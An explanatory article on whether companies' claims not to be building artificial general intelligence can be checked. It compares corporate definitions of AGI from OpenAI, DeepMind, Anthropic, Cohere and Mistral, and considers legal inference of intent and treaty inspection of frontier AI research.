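# Can a company's claim that it is not building artificial general intelligence be verified? Corporate definitions of AGI and the evidence for intent

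## What AGI means and what a company denies when it says it is not building it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual or economic tasks. Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a face-recognition system, does only one job. Superintelligence, which people often confuse with AGI, means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, both set out to build AGI. Some companies say they are not building it. Investments, contracts and lawsuits have depended on companies' statements that they are or are not building AGI, so it matters whether an outsider can check them.

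A company's denial that it is building AGI is hard to check for two reasons. AGI has no agreed definition, so it can be unclear what the company has denied. And to confirm the denial, outsiders would have to show that something is absent from an organisation they mostly cannot see into.

### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about the arms races that new technologies might set off. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Under his definition, what mattered was whether a machine could do work such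 as running a mine or planning a battle, regardless of whether it was conscious.

Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and the term became popular through a second, independent coinage. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, and he still concedes that no real intelligence is ever totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means.

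The lack of a measurable threshold hardly mattered when researchers adopted the term AGI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, describes the term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Some researchers thought the field had lost sight of broadly capable machines and wanted a shared name for that goal.

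Companies then adopted the term. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and put the phrase on the front page of its first business plan, making DeepMind the first company to pursue AGI as a business goal, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* OpenAI followed in 2015. A term that had served to rally researchers now had to work in mission statements and, before long, in contracts.

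### Why there is no agreed test

AGI is hard to define precisely. An early definition, in Goertzel's book, required a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and the ability to solve a variety of complex problems. Legg has more recently described AGI as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Kahn asks which things and which people this definition covers.

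*The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, turns that complaint into an argument that "human-level" cannot define anything by itself. People differ in ability, education, culture and the tools they have. Nobody has settled on a standard list of tasks, a way of combining different abilities, or the time and resources the person and the system may each use. Until someone specifies all of these, the claim that a system performs at human level has no reference point.

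Many people have stipulated definitions of AGI, but their definitions measure different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares several well-known proposals. One grades how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. Another draws on the psychology of human intelligence to compare a system's mental abilities with those of a well-educated adult. A third measures how efficiently a system learns something new, regardless of what it can already do. He concludes that these are three separate quantities, rather than three estimates of the same one. He then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and it held only under the performance-based definition. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise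 is better as an illustration than as a measurement. His conclusion that the definitions measure different quantities does not depend on the scores.

Generality and intelligence are also separate properties. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, therefore holds that AGI arrived with those early language models. Joscha Bach, who like Goertzel belongs to the older AGI community, thinks today's much stronger models still fall short, because a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. The two could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise attributes much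 of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition.

More capable models have not settled what counts as AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition, test or threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. The society, which has a conference and journal on AGI, added: "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

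Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe an "illusion of consensus" in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. They were writing about researchers who pursue AGI, but the same illusion arises when a company denies that it is building AGI. Each listener assumes their own definition, and the company may not have meant any of them.

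### Intention, activity and capability

Even with the definition fixed, "we are not building AGI" can mean at least three things: the company does not aim to build AGI, it does no work that leads to AGI, or it has no system that qualifies as AGI.

An invented company, Larkspur, sells translation software and wants only to improve its translations. Its engineers find that large general models translate best, so they train a bigger one each year, and the latest turns out to do most office work as well as the staff do. Larkspur can truthfully say that it never aimed at AGI, even though it has built this system.

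In another version of the story, the founder has always wanted AGI, buys a finished copy of a qualifying model from another laboratory, and closes Larkspur's own research group. "We do no work towards AGI" is then true, even though the company has both the aim and the system. If instead the founder wants AGI and the researchers work on it every day, but their best model still cannot reliably manage a diary, "We do not have AGI" is true, but denying the aim or the work would be false.

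So a truthful denial on one count leaves the other two open, and a company that says only "we are not building AGI" has not committed itself to any of them. It can respond to questions about its training runs by saying that it meant its goals, and to questions about its goals by pointing to the failings of its current product.

The claims also go out of date at different rates. A company's intention can change overnight, with a new chief executive or a good quarter, so even a sincere denial may soon be out of date. Its capability changes when a training run ends, sometimes in ways that surprise the people running it. Its activity is the slowest to start and stop, because work at the leading edge requires buildings, chips and a great deal of money.

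### How one model can serve a narrow product and a general aim

Work towards AGI often looks like ordinary product work because of how developers now build AI, so checking a company's activities may not show whether it is building AGI.

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Developers train the model on examples rather than writing rules for it to follow. A language model gets a passage of text and predicts the next word. When it predicts badly, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. This first stage, called pre-training, repeats the process over billions or trillions of examples and produces a "base model" with broad information about the world. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the base model with selected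 examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, gives this account and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. Real runs take weeks or months. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of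 its time.

Most of a model's generality comes from pre-training, which does not commit the developer to any product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of training a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. A firm can also build its customer-service chatbot on another firm's model. The customer sees a narrow tool, but the underlying model can also write code and summarise contracts.

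This makes two companies with very different aims look alike. A company that wants only to sell the best customer-service tool trains a large general model because that makes the tool good, while a company that wants AGI sells a customer-service tool to pay for the chips. Both may buy the same hardware, hire the same sort of engineer and run much the same training jobs. A denial of activity is easier to believe from a company that only rents someone else's model.

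Researchers disagree about whether large-scale training counts as "work that leads there." Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it opens the way to a much broader capacity. On that view, every developer of a large language model does AGI work, whether or not it intends to. If Bach is right that real intelligence needs a far more efficient kind of learner, many of these developers could sincerely deny doing AGI work.

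### Why the negative is harder to prove

Given a definition of AGI, a company that says it has AGI can prove it by letting others try a single system. A company that says it has no such system, or is not working on one, must account for everything it has and does, because a single exception would make the statement false.

In 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. The discovery showed that checking only the material a state had declared was not enough, so the IAEA began looking for ways to detect what states had not declared. In 1995, its board reaffirmed that inspections should establish whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete, according to a chronology from the US Department of Energy (2021). Completeness is harder to establish. In one annual count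 reported by Nuclear Engineering International, 136 states had accepted the fullest set of inspection agreements, but the IAEA could conclude for only 74 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

Researchers trying to verify promises about AI meet the same problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers an operator who tries to prove to an auditor that no undeclared work ran on a particular computer cluster, but it does not cover computers the operator has hidden elsewhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on verification built into computing hardware, allows for "limited negative claims about what has not been done", but only for a data centre where inspectors can account for all or nearly all of the significant work.

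Gubrud's 1997 paper considered whether a promise not to build something can be verified. He argued that a promise not to produce huge masses of weapons "is not an unverifiable commitment", since states could open their territory to monitoring and a large build-up would be noticeable. The argument applies to AI only where large physical facilities are concerned. A nuclear inspector knows what enriched uranium is, but an inspector with a complete list of a company's training runs would still need a definition of AGI to decide which of them counted, and other evidence to establish their purpose.

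If AGI must be able to do every task on some list, one clear failure shows that a system is not AGI. Capability may therefore seem the easiest of the three denials to support, but the failure rules out only the system tested. Within days of the September 2026 claims about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and said it came from an internal model more capable than Astra. AGI Society used the episode to warn against crediting one system with another's abilities. The episode also shows that outsiders can learn little about a company's best system from a released product.

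Outsiders have little information with which to check such a claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most advanced models, and least about systems that companies use only internally. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in an interview for *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence* (O'Brien, 2024) that "governments only know what these companies decide to tell them."

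### What a company gains by saying either

If companies had no stake in the answer, their word might do. They have a stake on both sides.

Having AGI as a goal helps a company recruit researchers and attract investors. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told O'Brien that many researchers would choose a well-funded institute whose goal is AGI over an old-school one. Kahn notes that leading AI companies with combined valuations above $1 trillion say they are racing towards AGI, and some critics think they like the term because its vagueness makes it easy to claim great progress. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI is "a very good marketing slogan."

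A denial can also be useful with governments, business partners and courts. Some government policies refer to AGI and may not apply to a company whose work falls outside the definition. Under OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights stopped at AGI, so both companies had a financial interest in when anyone used the term. Courts may have to weigh a denial like the one Elon Musk made in April 2026, when he said under oath that Tesla, his car company, was not pursuing AGI.

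A given statement may still be true, but all this affects how strong it is as evidence. A disavowal is fairly good evidence of what a company's managers believe if it drives away recruits and investors, but much weaker evidence if it does the company no harm and helps it in a lawsuit. The same executives may address investors one week and a judge the next, so a reader needs to know when they spoke, and to whom, before comparing their statements.

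## How AI companies define AGI

Some AI companies have published a definition of AGI. Others name AGI as their goal without saying what would count as reaching it, and a few that sell AI to businesses say they have little interest in it. The definitions differ over what to measure, which people a system has to outperform, and whether physical work counts. A company can therefore be pursuing AGI under one definition but not another.

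### OpenAI

The most widely quoted corporate definition is in the Charter, a short statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The measure is performance at paid work, regardless of whether a system thinks the way people do, although The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) paraphrased the goal at the time as making machines smarter than people. The definition excludes tools that need a person to direct each step ("highly autonomous") and systems that excel in only a few professions ("most").

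OpenAI did not specify whether to count work by jobs, hours or wages, or whether a system has to outperform the average worker or the best one. It also did not exclude physical work, so on a plain reading plumbing and nursing count, since people pay for them. The plural "systems" leaves unclear whether one system must do all this or a collection of specialised ones could do it together.

OpenAI's company page *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives another definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. A model that reasons better than nearly everyone but loses track of a project after an hour might meet this definition but not the Charter's.

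OpenAI's stated aim has shifted too. In its Charter, OpenAI committed to trying to build AGI itself, but said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The mission was to "ensure" that AGI benefits everyone, which a company could do without building it. In *Who's Involved*, a list of companies that intend to build AGI or superintelligence, Aguirre found that OpenAI had changed the wording in some documents to "build" AGI that is safe and benefits everyone.

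In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale for tracking its progress towards AGI:

1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. "Reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents that can take actions.
4. Systems that can help with invention.
5. Systems that can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the scale does not include AGI. AGI could be level 5, level 4 or a level beyond the list. Level 5 does not match the Charter's definition, since a system that could run a small accounting firm would do the work of an organisation without outperforming people at most valuable work. Goldman also quotes OpenAI's description of its structure at the time,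 which said that "the board determines when we've attained AGI". The October 2025 agreement with Microsoft requires an independent panel to verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI.

By 2025, OpenAI had stopped picturing AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as "just one point" in a series of steadily more useful systems. OpenAI still says in the document that it is developing AGI. But if progress is continuous, someone has to choose the point at which to start calling systems AGI, and OpenAI does not say where that point is.

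The Decoder noted that the gradual view suits OpenAI's business because it makes releasing products part of the safety method. It also reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed the company's account of its earlier thinking about AGI. OpenAI had attributed its caution over GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019, to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage replied that the company had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already the gradual approach.

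The most recent statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), is the least detailed. It restates OpenAI's mission with the word "ensure" and refers to giving people "truly general AI", but defines neither that phrase nor AGI. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises to be open about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. That promise does not clearly cover a change in what the company means by AGI.

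### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a scale that rates AI systems on performance and generality. Its performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system at least matches the median skilled adult, an expert system the 90th percentile and a virtuoso system the 99th. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a translation system is compared with people who know both languages. Superhuman systems outperform everyone, and Goldman notes that this level includes things no person can do, such as decoding other people's thoughts.

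The ladder covers cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical work. It also leaves out autonomy, which the researchers treat separately as a question of how people choose to use a system. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, requires autonomy and does not exclude physical work.

DeepMind's 2023 scale has no single level marked AGI. The researchers placed the chatbots of the day at "emerging", the lowest level of AGI, and said that no general system had reached a higher one. In April 2025, DeepMind's safety team used a much more demanding definition in a paper on preventing severe harm from AGI. It took the term to mean systems at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The two papers are compatible, because the second picks a high level on the 2023 scale. But a DeepMind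 employee who said "we do not have AGI" in 2025 would have been making a quite different claim depending on which paper they had in mind.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone on a task for days or weeks and use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. It would have no body, but it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. This is a far higher intellectual standard than the Charter's, which a system could meet by doing ordinary jobs slightly better than ordinary workers.

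Aguirre remarks that many people would consider "powerful AI" equivalent to AGI, and that Amodei had not explicitly said he wanted to build it. However, Newsio's *Cohere co-founder sees big AI opportunity in enterprise* (2025), a reprint of a CNBC interview, states that both OpenAI and Anthropic have made superintelligence their goal. Anyone who cites Anthropic as a company that intends to build AGI is therefore relying partly on other people's interpretation of its wording.

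### Companies that state a goal without a definition

Aguirre's list, from about early 2025, quotes several other companies on their goals. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence" and make it widely available. Elon Musk described the overarching goal of his AI company, xAI, as building "a good AGI" to understand the universe. None of these statements includes a measure of general intelligence, a group of people to compare the system with, or anyone to judge the result.

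Chinese developers have been as open about the goal. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said that the company wants to "explore the essence of AGI", and DeepSeek has mentioned "our shared AGI goals" in writing to other developers. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, expects stronger general models, combined with training by trial and reward, to bring the company closer to AGI. According to Aguirre's list, Zhipu AI was developing video-generation technology as a pathway to AGI. Without that statement, an outsider would have had little reason to classify the work as AGI research, because a video generator looks like an ordinary consumer product.

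Some companies now talk about superintelligence instead of AGI. In July 2025, Zuckerberg published a post called "Personal Superintelligence", and Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, says that it has "one goal and one product". Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who thinks AGI has already arrived, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. This shift makes a denial harder to interpret, since a company could say that it is not pursuing AGI when it is aiming at something more powerful.

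The definition of AGI that has mattered most to Microsoft was in its contract with OpenAI, which tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", The Decoder reported.

| Company and date | Term | What it measures | Compared with | Who decides | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
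| OpenAI, 2018 | AGI | Share of economically valuable work, done autonomously | "Humans", not specified | OpenAI's board, as of 2024 | Not excluded |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Five levels, none labelled AGI | Conversation, problem-solving, action, invention, running an organisation | A person with a doctorate at level 2, an organisation at level 5 | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 and 2025 | Levels of AGI | Performance and range on cognitive tasks | Skilled adults, by percentile | Nobody named | Excluded |
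| Anthropic, 2024 | Powerful AI | Intellect across fields, and long independent tasks | Nobel Prize winners | Nobody named | Only through equipment that a computer controls |
| Microsoft, in its contract with OpenAI | AGI | Profit, about $100 billion | Nobody, for the profit test | The parties, under the contract | Not stated |
| Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, in the goals quoted above | General intelligence, superintelligence or AGI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

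### Cohere: "ROI over AGI"

Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses and governments, has distanced itself from AGI more persistently than any other well-known developer. Its staff use the slogan "ROI (return on investment) over AGI". But its executives have distanced the company from several different things over the years, and they disagree with one another about AGI.

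Saurabh Baji, then Cohere's head of engineering, gave the clearest statement of the company's aim in 2024. He told Analytics India Magazine, in *Cohere Picks Enterprise AI Needs Over ‘Abstract Concepts Like AGI’*, that Cohere was concentrating on products for businesses "rather than pursuing abstract concepts like AGI". The magazine added "at least for now", and Baji's statement describes current priorities more than a lasting commitment.

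Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, claims that the current approach will not produce AGI. Balakrishnan (2024) reports in *Cohere’s Nick Frosst says it’s time to stop chasing artificial general intelligence* that Frosst told a Toronto conference the industry could not keep throwing money at the goal. "As a scientist, I really don't think that's ever going to happen," he said. If he is right, neither Cohere's work nor OpenAI's can lead to AGI, whatever the companies intend.

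A year later, in BetaKit's *Academically disingenuous*, Frosst gave his own definition of AGI: "treating a computer like a person". This describes how people behave towards a machine, so no test of the machine's abilities could show whether Cohere had achieved it. The definition fits his remark, quoted by Maclean's, that he has no desire to build "a god inside a computer".

Other statements from Cohere are about hype and don't establish whether the company is building AGI. Joelle Pineau, its chief AI officer, told AFP that "we don't spend a lot of time talking about AGI" (The Star, *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*, 2026). A company quietly working towards AGI could truthfully say the same. In its safety framework, Cohere (2025) likewise said that it was focusing on practical challenges and not on "speculative risks", which describes only the dangers it worries about.

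Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, later gave a nearly opposite answer. In a June 2026 interview, Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk*, the host asked whether AGI had arrived. Gomez replied, "In many respects, yes," because models could exceed human ability at more or less any problem that developers pointed them at. Models had improved a great deal since Frosst's remarks, which may explain some of the difference. But Gomez was judging what a system can do, while Frosst was objecting to treating it as a person, so both founders could be sincere without either having changed his mind.

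Cohere has a commercial reason to express indifference to AGI, so its slogan alone is weak evidence of its intent. Frosst told CNBC that customers in banking and health care ask him about automating payroll and detecting fraud, and that none has ever asked about AGI. He also said that Cohere's thrift appeals to investors. However, the company may be giving up some publicity through its restraint, since Pineau conceded that talking up AI doom might win it "a lot more air time".

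Cohere's product choices are better evidence. Frosst told BetaKit that the company trained two of its recent models to fit on two graphics processors, the chips that run AI, because many customers cannot afford more. Cohere also installs models on its customers' machines, so customers can see how much hardware a model needs. A company trying to build the most capable system would probably not limit its best model to two processors. However, the limit applies only to what Cohere sells, and customers cannot see what else it trains.

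### Mistral: the most intelligent systems possible

The French developer Mistral also sells AI mainly to businesses, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has rejected AGI in stronger terms than anyone at Cohere. He told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as a "strong atheist", he did not believe in AGI (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

Mensch was rejecting a belief and the quasi-religious language around it. He did not say that Mistral would limit how capable its systems become, and his later statements suggest that it would not. In May 2026 he described the company's aim as "the most intelligent systems possible", which Mistral would then adapt to have the greatest effect on businesses, according to an AFP report carried by Space War. He saw "absolutely no sense" in the idea of AGI running amok because, he said, Mistral always deploys its systems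 where it can unplug them.

By October, Mensch was saying that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026). Later that month, he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI. The head of DeepL, a translation company, similarly said, "We need our own models" (Constantin, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, 2026).

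Mistral therefore rejects the term "AGI" and the hype around it, but not the goal of building it, if AGI means a high level of general ability. Mensch wanted to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and two of those three say outright that they are building AGI. If those companies build AGI, a company that matches their models will have built it too, regardless of its chief executive's beliefs.

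### How one research programme can count under one definition and not another

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which work the definition includes, even when everyone agrees on what the system can do. In a hypothetical economy, employers pay $100 in wages each day, $60 for desk work and $40 for physical work. A company builds software that does $45 worth of the desk work better than the people who now do it. That is three-quarters of the desk work but only 45% of all work. The company has a strong claim to AGI if the definition leaves out physical tasks, but it falls short if "most economically valuable work" includes them.

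Suppose a second company makes robots that do $10 worth of the physical work better than people can. DeepMind's ladder leaves out physical tasks, so these robots would not count. Under the Charter, they would bring the total to $55, more than half, but only if products from two companies can count together as AGI. If one company bought the other, it would own "systems" that together pass the test, even though the technology is the same.

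The answer also depends on which people the software has to outperform. It may do better than the average bookkeeper but not the best one, so the $45 would shrink if the standard were the best bookkeeper. The answer can also change over time. When software makes a task cheap, employers pay less for it and people move to other work, so a system that does everything it did last year could account for a smaller share of valuable work.

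Cohere's actual work shows the same effect. It trains general language models and sells agents that carry out multi-step tasks in finance, personnel and customer support. DeepMind's 2023 ladder already classed language models of this kind as "emerging" AGI, so by that measure Cohere has been building AGI for years. Under the 99th-percentile standard of 2025 or Amodei's Nobel standard, a company content with models good enough for office work is not trying to build AGI. Under Frosst's definition, there is hardly any question of whether Cohere is building it.

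The answer is least certain under the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Gomez told Newcomer that the vast majority of work in large, long-established organisations is not writing software, and that "all of that is going to be done by machines". He was predicting what AI in general would do, and may not have meant that a single system would do all of it. Even so, a company that set out to automate most office work would be pursuing a large part of what OpenAI calls AGI, whether or not it used the term.

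Definitions also differ on whether they include work with a narrow purpose but broad results, with those based on general ability including it and those based on purpose excluding it. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models, unlike people, have no clean division between language and reasoning, so training a model to write better reports may also make it better at planning and arithmetic.

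This may be why Frosst objects to using a definition of AGI in law. He told BetaKit that the worst thing a regulator could do would be to "pick this random benchmark", decide that it represents AGI and shut down any development on it. His stated objection is that the test would be arbitrary, but such a rule could also restrict companies that had never aimed at AGI, including his own.

Of these companies' denials, Cohere's is the easiest to check. "We're not trying to compete at the very frontier," Gomez said of the company, calling the contest over who can spend the most money "a losing race". His statement does not mention AGI, so outsiders can test it without first agreeing on what AGI is. They can compare Cohere's released models with its rivals' and estimate what it spends on chips.

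## Three views on whether a stated intention not to build AGI can be checked

Outsiders can check Gomez's remark that Cohere is not competing at the frontier, because it concerns what the company spends and releases. Intentions are harder to check, and people disagree about whether outsiders can check them at all. Lawyers answer that courts work out what people intended all the time. Researchers who design AI treaties would rather limit what companies do and send inspectors to check. Critics of the term "AGI" doubt that anyone can confirm or refute a claim about something nobody has defined.

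The judges were dealing with fraud, the treaty researchers with superintelligence and the critics mostly with hype. Hardly any of them were discussing a company's denial that it is building AGI, so applying their arguments to one takes some extrapolation.

### Courts infer intentions from documents and conduct

The legal view, implicit in how courts have handled fraud for well over a century, is that a statement about one's plans can be false even before anything has happened. The classic case is *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, decided by the English Court of Appeal in 1885. The directors of a company had asked the public to lend it money. Their prospectus said that they would spend the money on altering the company's buildings and expanding the business, but they meant to pay off debts. Lord Justice Bowen said that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the ...". Directors who misdescribe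 their plans therefore misstate a fact, and the court found against them.

A company would be in much the same position if it raised money to build a customer-service tool while its directors planned to spend the money on AGI.

An American court quoted Bowen in *Clarkson v. Pruett* (1918), a dispute over a promise of marriage that the woman allegedly never meant to keep. The court also cited the example of a man who buys property on credit while intending not to pay, which is fraud. A buyer who meant to pay and later changed his mind has broken his promise, but he did not lie when he made it. Likewise, a company that sincerely denied in March that it was pursuing AGI, then began pursuing it in June, did not lie, though it might be in breach of contract if it had promised not to pursue AGI.

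Courts decide whether a speaker believed his own statement partly by looking at the grounds he had for it. In *Derry v Peek*, an 1889 case about a tramway company's prospectus, Lord Herschell said that a man's "mere assertion" of belief was not conclusive proof, as the legal research service Alexi quotes him. If the man had no reasonable grounds at all, a court may conclude that he never held the belief. But Herschell distinguished evidence of fraud from fraud itself, and a foolish belief is not fraud if it is honestly held. Frosst, the Cohere co-founder who said he did not think AGI was ever going to happen, could therefore train larger and larger models and still truthfully deny that he meant to build it, so a court would ask whether he really held that belief.

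In a case about AGI, the evidence would probably include board minutes, budgets, research plans, and messages to recruits and investors. Suppose a company's managers publicly deny that they are building AGI but call one project "the AGI effort" in their emails. The court could ask what the managers meant by "AGI" and whether they had told the public the opposite of what they told each other, without needing a definition that everyone accepts. This is lawyers' best answer to the complaint that AGI is undefined, but it depends on the power to make a company hand over its documents, which journalists and researchers lack.

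Bowen also made the main argument against relying on courts. In his remark about digestion, he called a state of mind "very difficult to prove". In a later case, *Angus v Clifford*, he said that nothing outside a man's mind is "an absolute indication of what is going on inside" (quoted by MacDonald Eggers, who writes on the law of deceit). A judge has to infer the intention and may be wrong.

Lawsuits are also better at exposing a false denial than at confirming a true one. If the company wins because the other side failed to prove a lie, that doesn't prove the company was sincere. Even a clear finding would cover only what the managers intended when they made the denial, perhaps years before the judgment.

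### Limits on activities that inspectors can check

Other researchers start from what a developer does. The most detailed recent proposal is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. Scher assumes that governments have agreed to halt the development of superintelligence and lists 28 ways they could check for violations. He is writing about treaties between states that distrust each other, but an outsider assessing a company's denial also can't rely on the other side's word.

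Progress in AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and a treaty could limit any of them. In one of Scher's examples, computer code could make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of its ability to do AI research. A developer can break a rule like this whatever its intentions. Larkspur, the invented translation company that never aimed at AGI, could break the 5% rule, and an inspector could establish that without asking about the company's aims.

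Scher's proposal builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty he wrote with colleagues. It would ban research that contributes to frontier AI but exempt narrow systems. Inspectors would review the training that developers run on monitored chips. A new method there would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research, even if the inspectors never found the laboratory.

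Scher also suggests that developers register their research plans in advance, mainly to prevent forbidden research from happening by accident. Registration would provide some evidence about intentions too, even though the rule covers only activities. If inspectors later found a forbidden project, either the reviewers had wrongly approved it or the developer had avoided registering it, and a developer that avoided registration could hardly say it had misunderstood the rules.

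Scher's system is built around inspection, but it also relies partly on what people say about their intentions and on the threat of punishment if they lie. One of his 28 mechanisms is a signed statement, renewed periodically, in which five or more employees from different divisions declare that no forbidden research is active or planned. His model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law under which chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' financial reports and face criminal penalties for false statements. He thinks the statements would be cheap to introduce but would not work against a highly competent adversary. He also proposes interviews with researchers and, as an extra layer of screening, lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for this.

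The largest gap in the proposal is that Scher deliberately leaves open which research to ban. People who disagree about AGI might well disagree about that too. Choosing what to restrict is somewhat easier than defining AGI, because a limit on training data only has to be something inspectors can measure. But limits that are easier to measure are more likely to miss what people were worried about. A company might stay within every limit and still reach AGI by a route nobody had thought to restrict.

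Inspections would not show that a denial was sincere, either. A company that wants AGI could keep to the limits for years while it waits for them to lapse. Supporters of inspection can reply that this hardly matters, since a company that keeps to well-chosen limits is not building AGI, whatever it wants. That is a good reply if the worry is about dangerous systems, but it does not help an investor or a judge who needs to know whether an executive told the truth.

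### The objection that nobody has defined the word

Some of the best-known critics of the term "AGI" are people who sell AI. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that it is "not a super useful term", in an interview reprinted by Newsio (2025). He said that companies and individuals define it differently. One definition he gave is an AI that does "a significant amount of the work in the world", but he said the nature of work keeps changing.

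He had been making similar remarks all year. In January he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, and said that you could find people who would call each of OpenAI's five levels AGI. At a conference that summer, he said that even the same person often defines it differently (AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025)). This last point is a difficulty for the lawyers, because a court can hold an executive to what he meant by a word only if his meaning was reasonably consistent.

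Altman concluded that the question "doesn't really matter", because models will keep improving and people will rely on them for more and more. If he is right, there is no particular point at which a company starts building AGI, and it is hard to know what a company is denying when it says it isn't building it. But Altman's own definition of AGI was evidently precise enough to rule out a model. He had also said that GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, fell short of that definition because it could not keep learning on its own.

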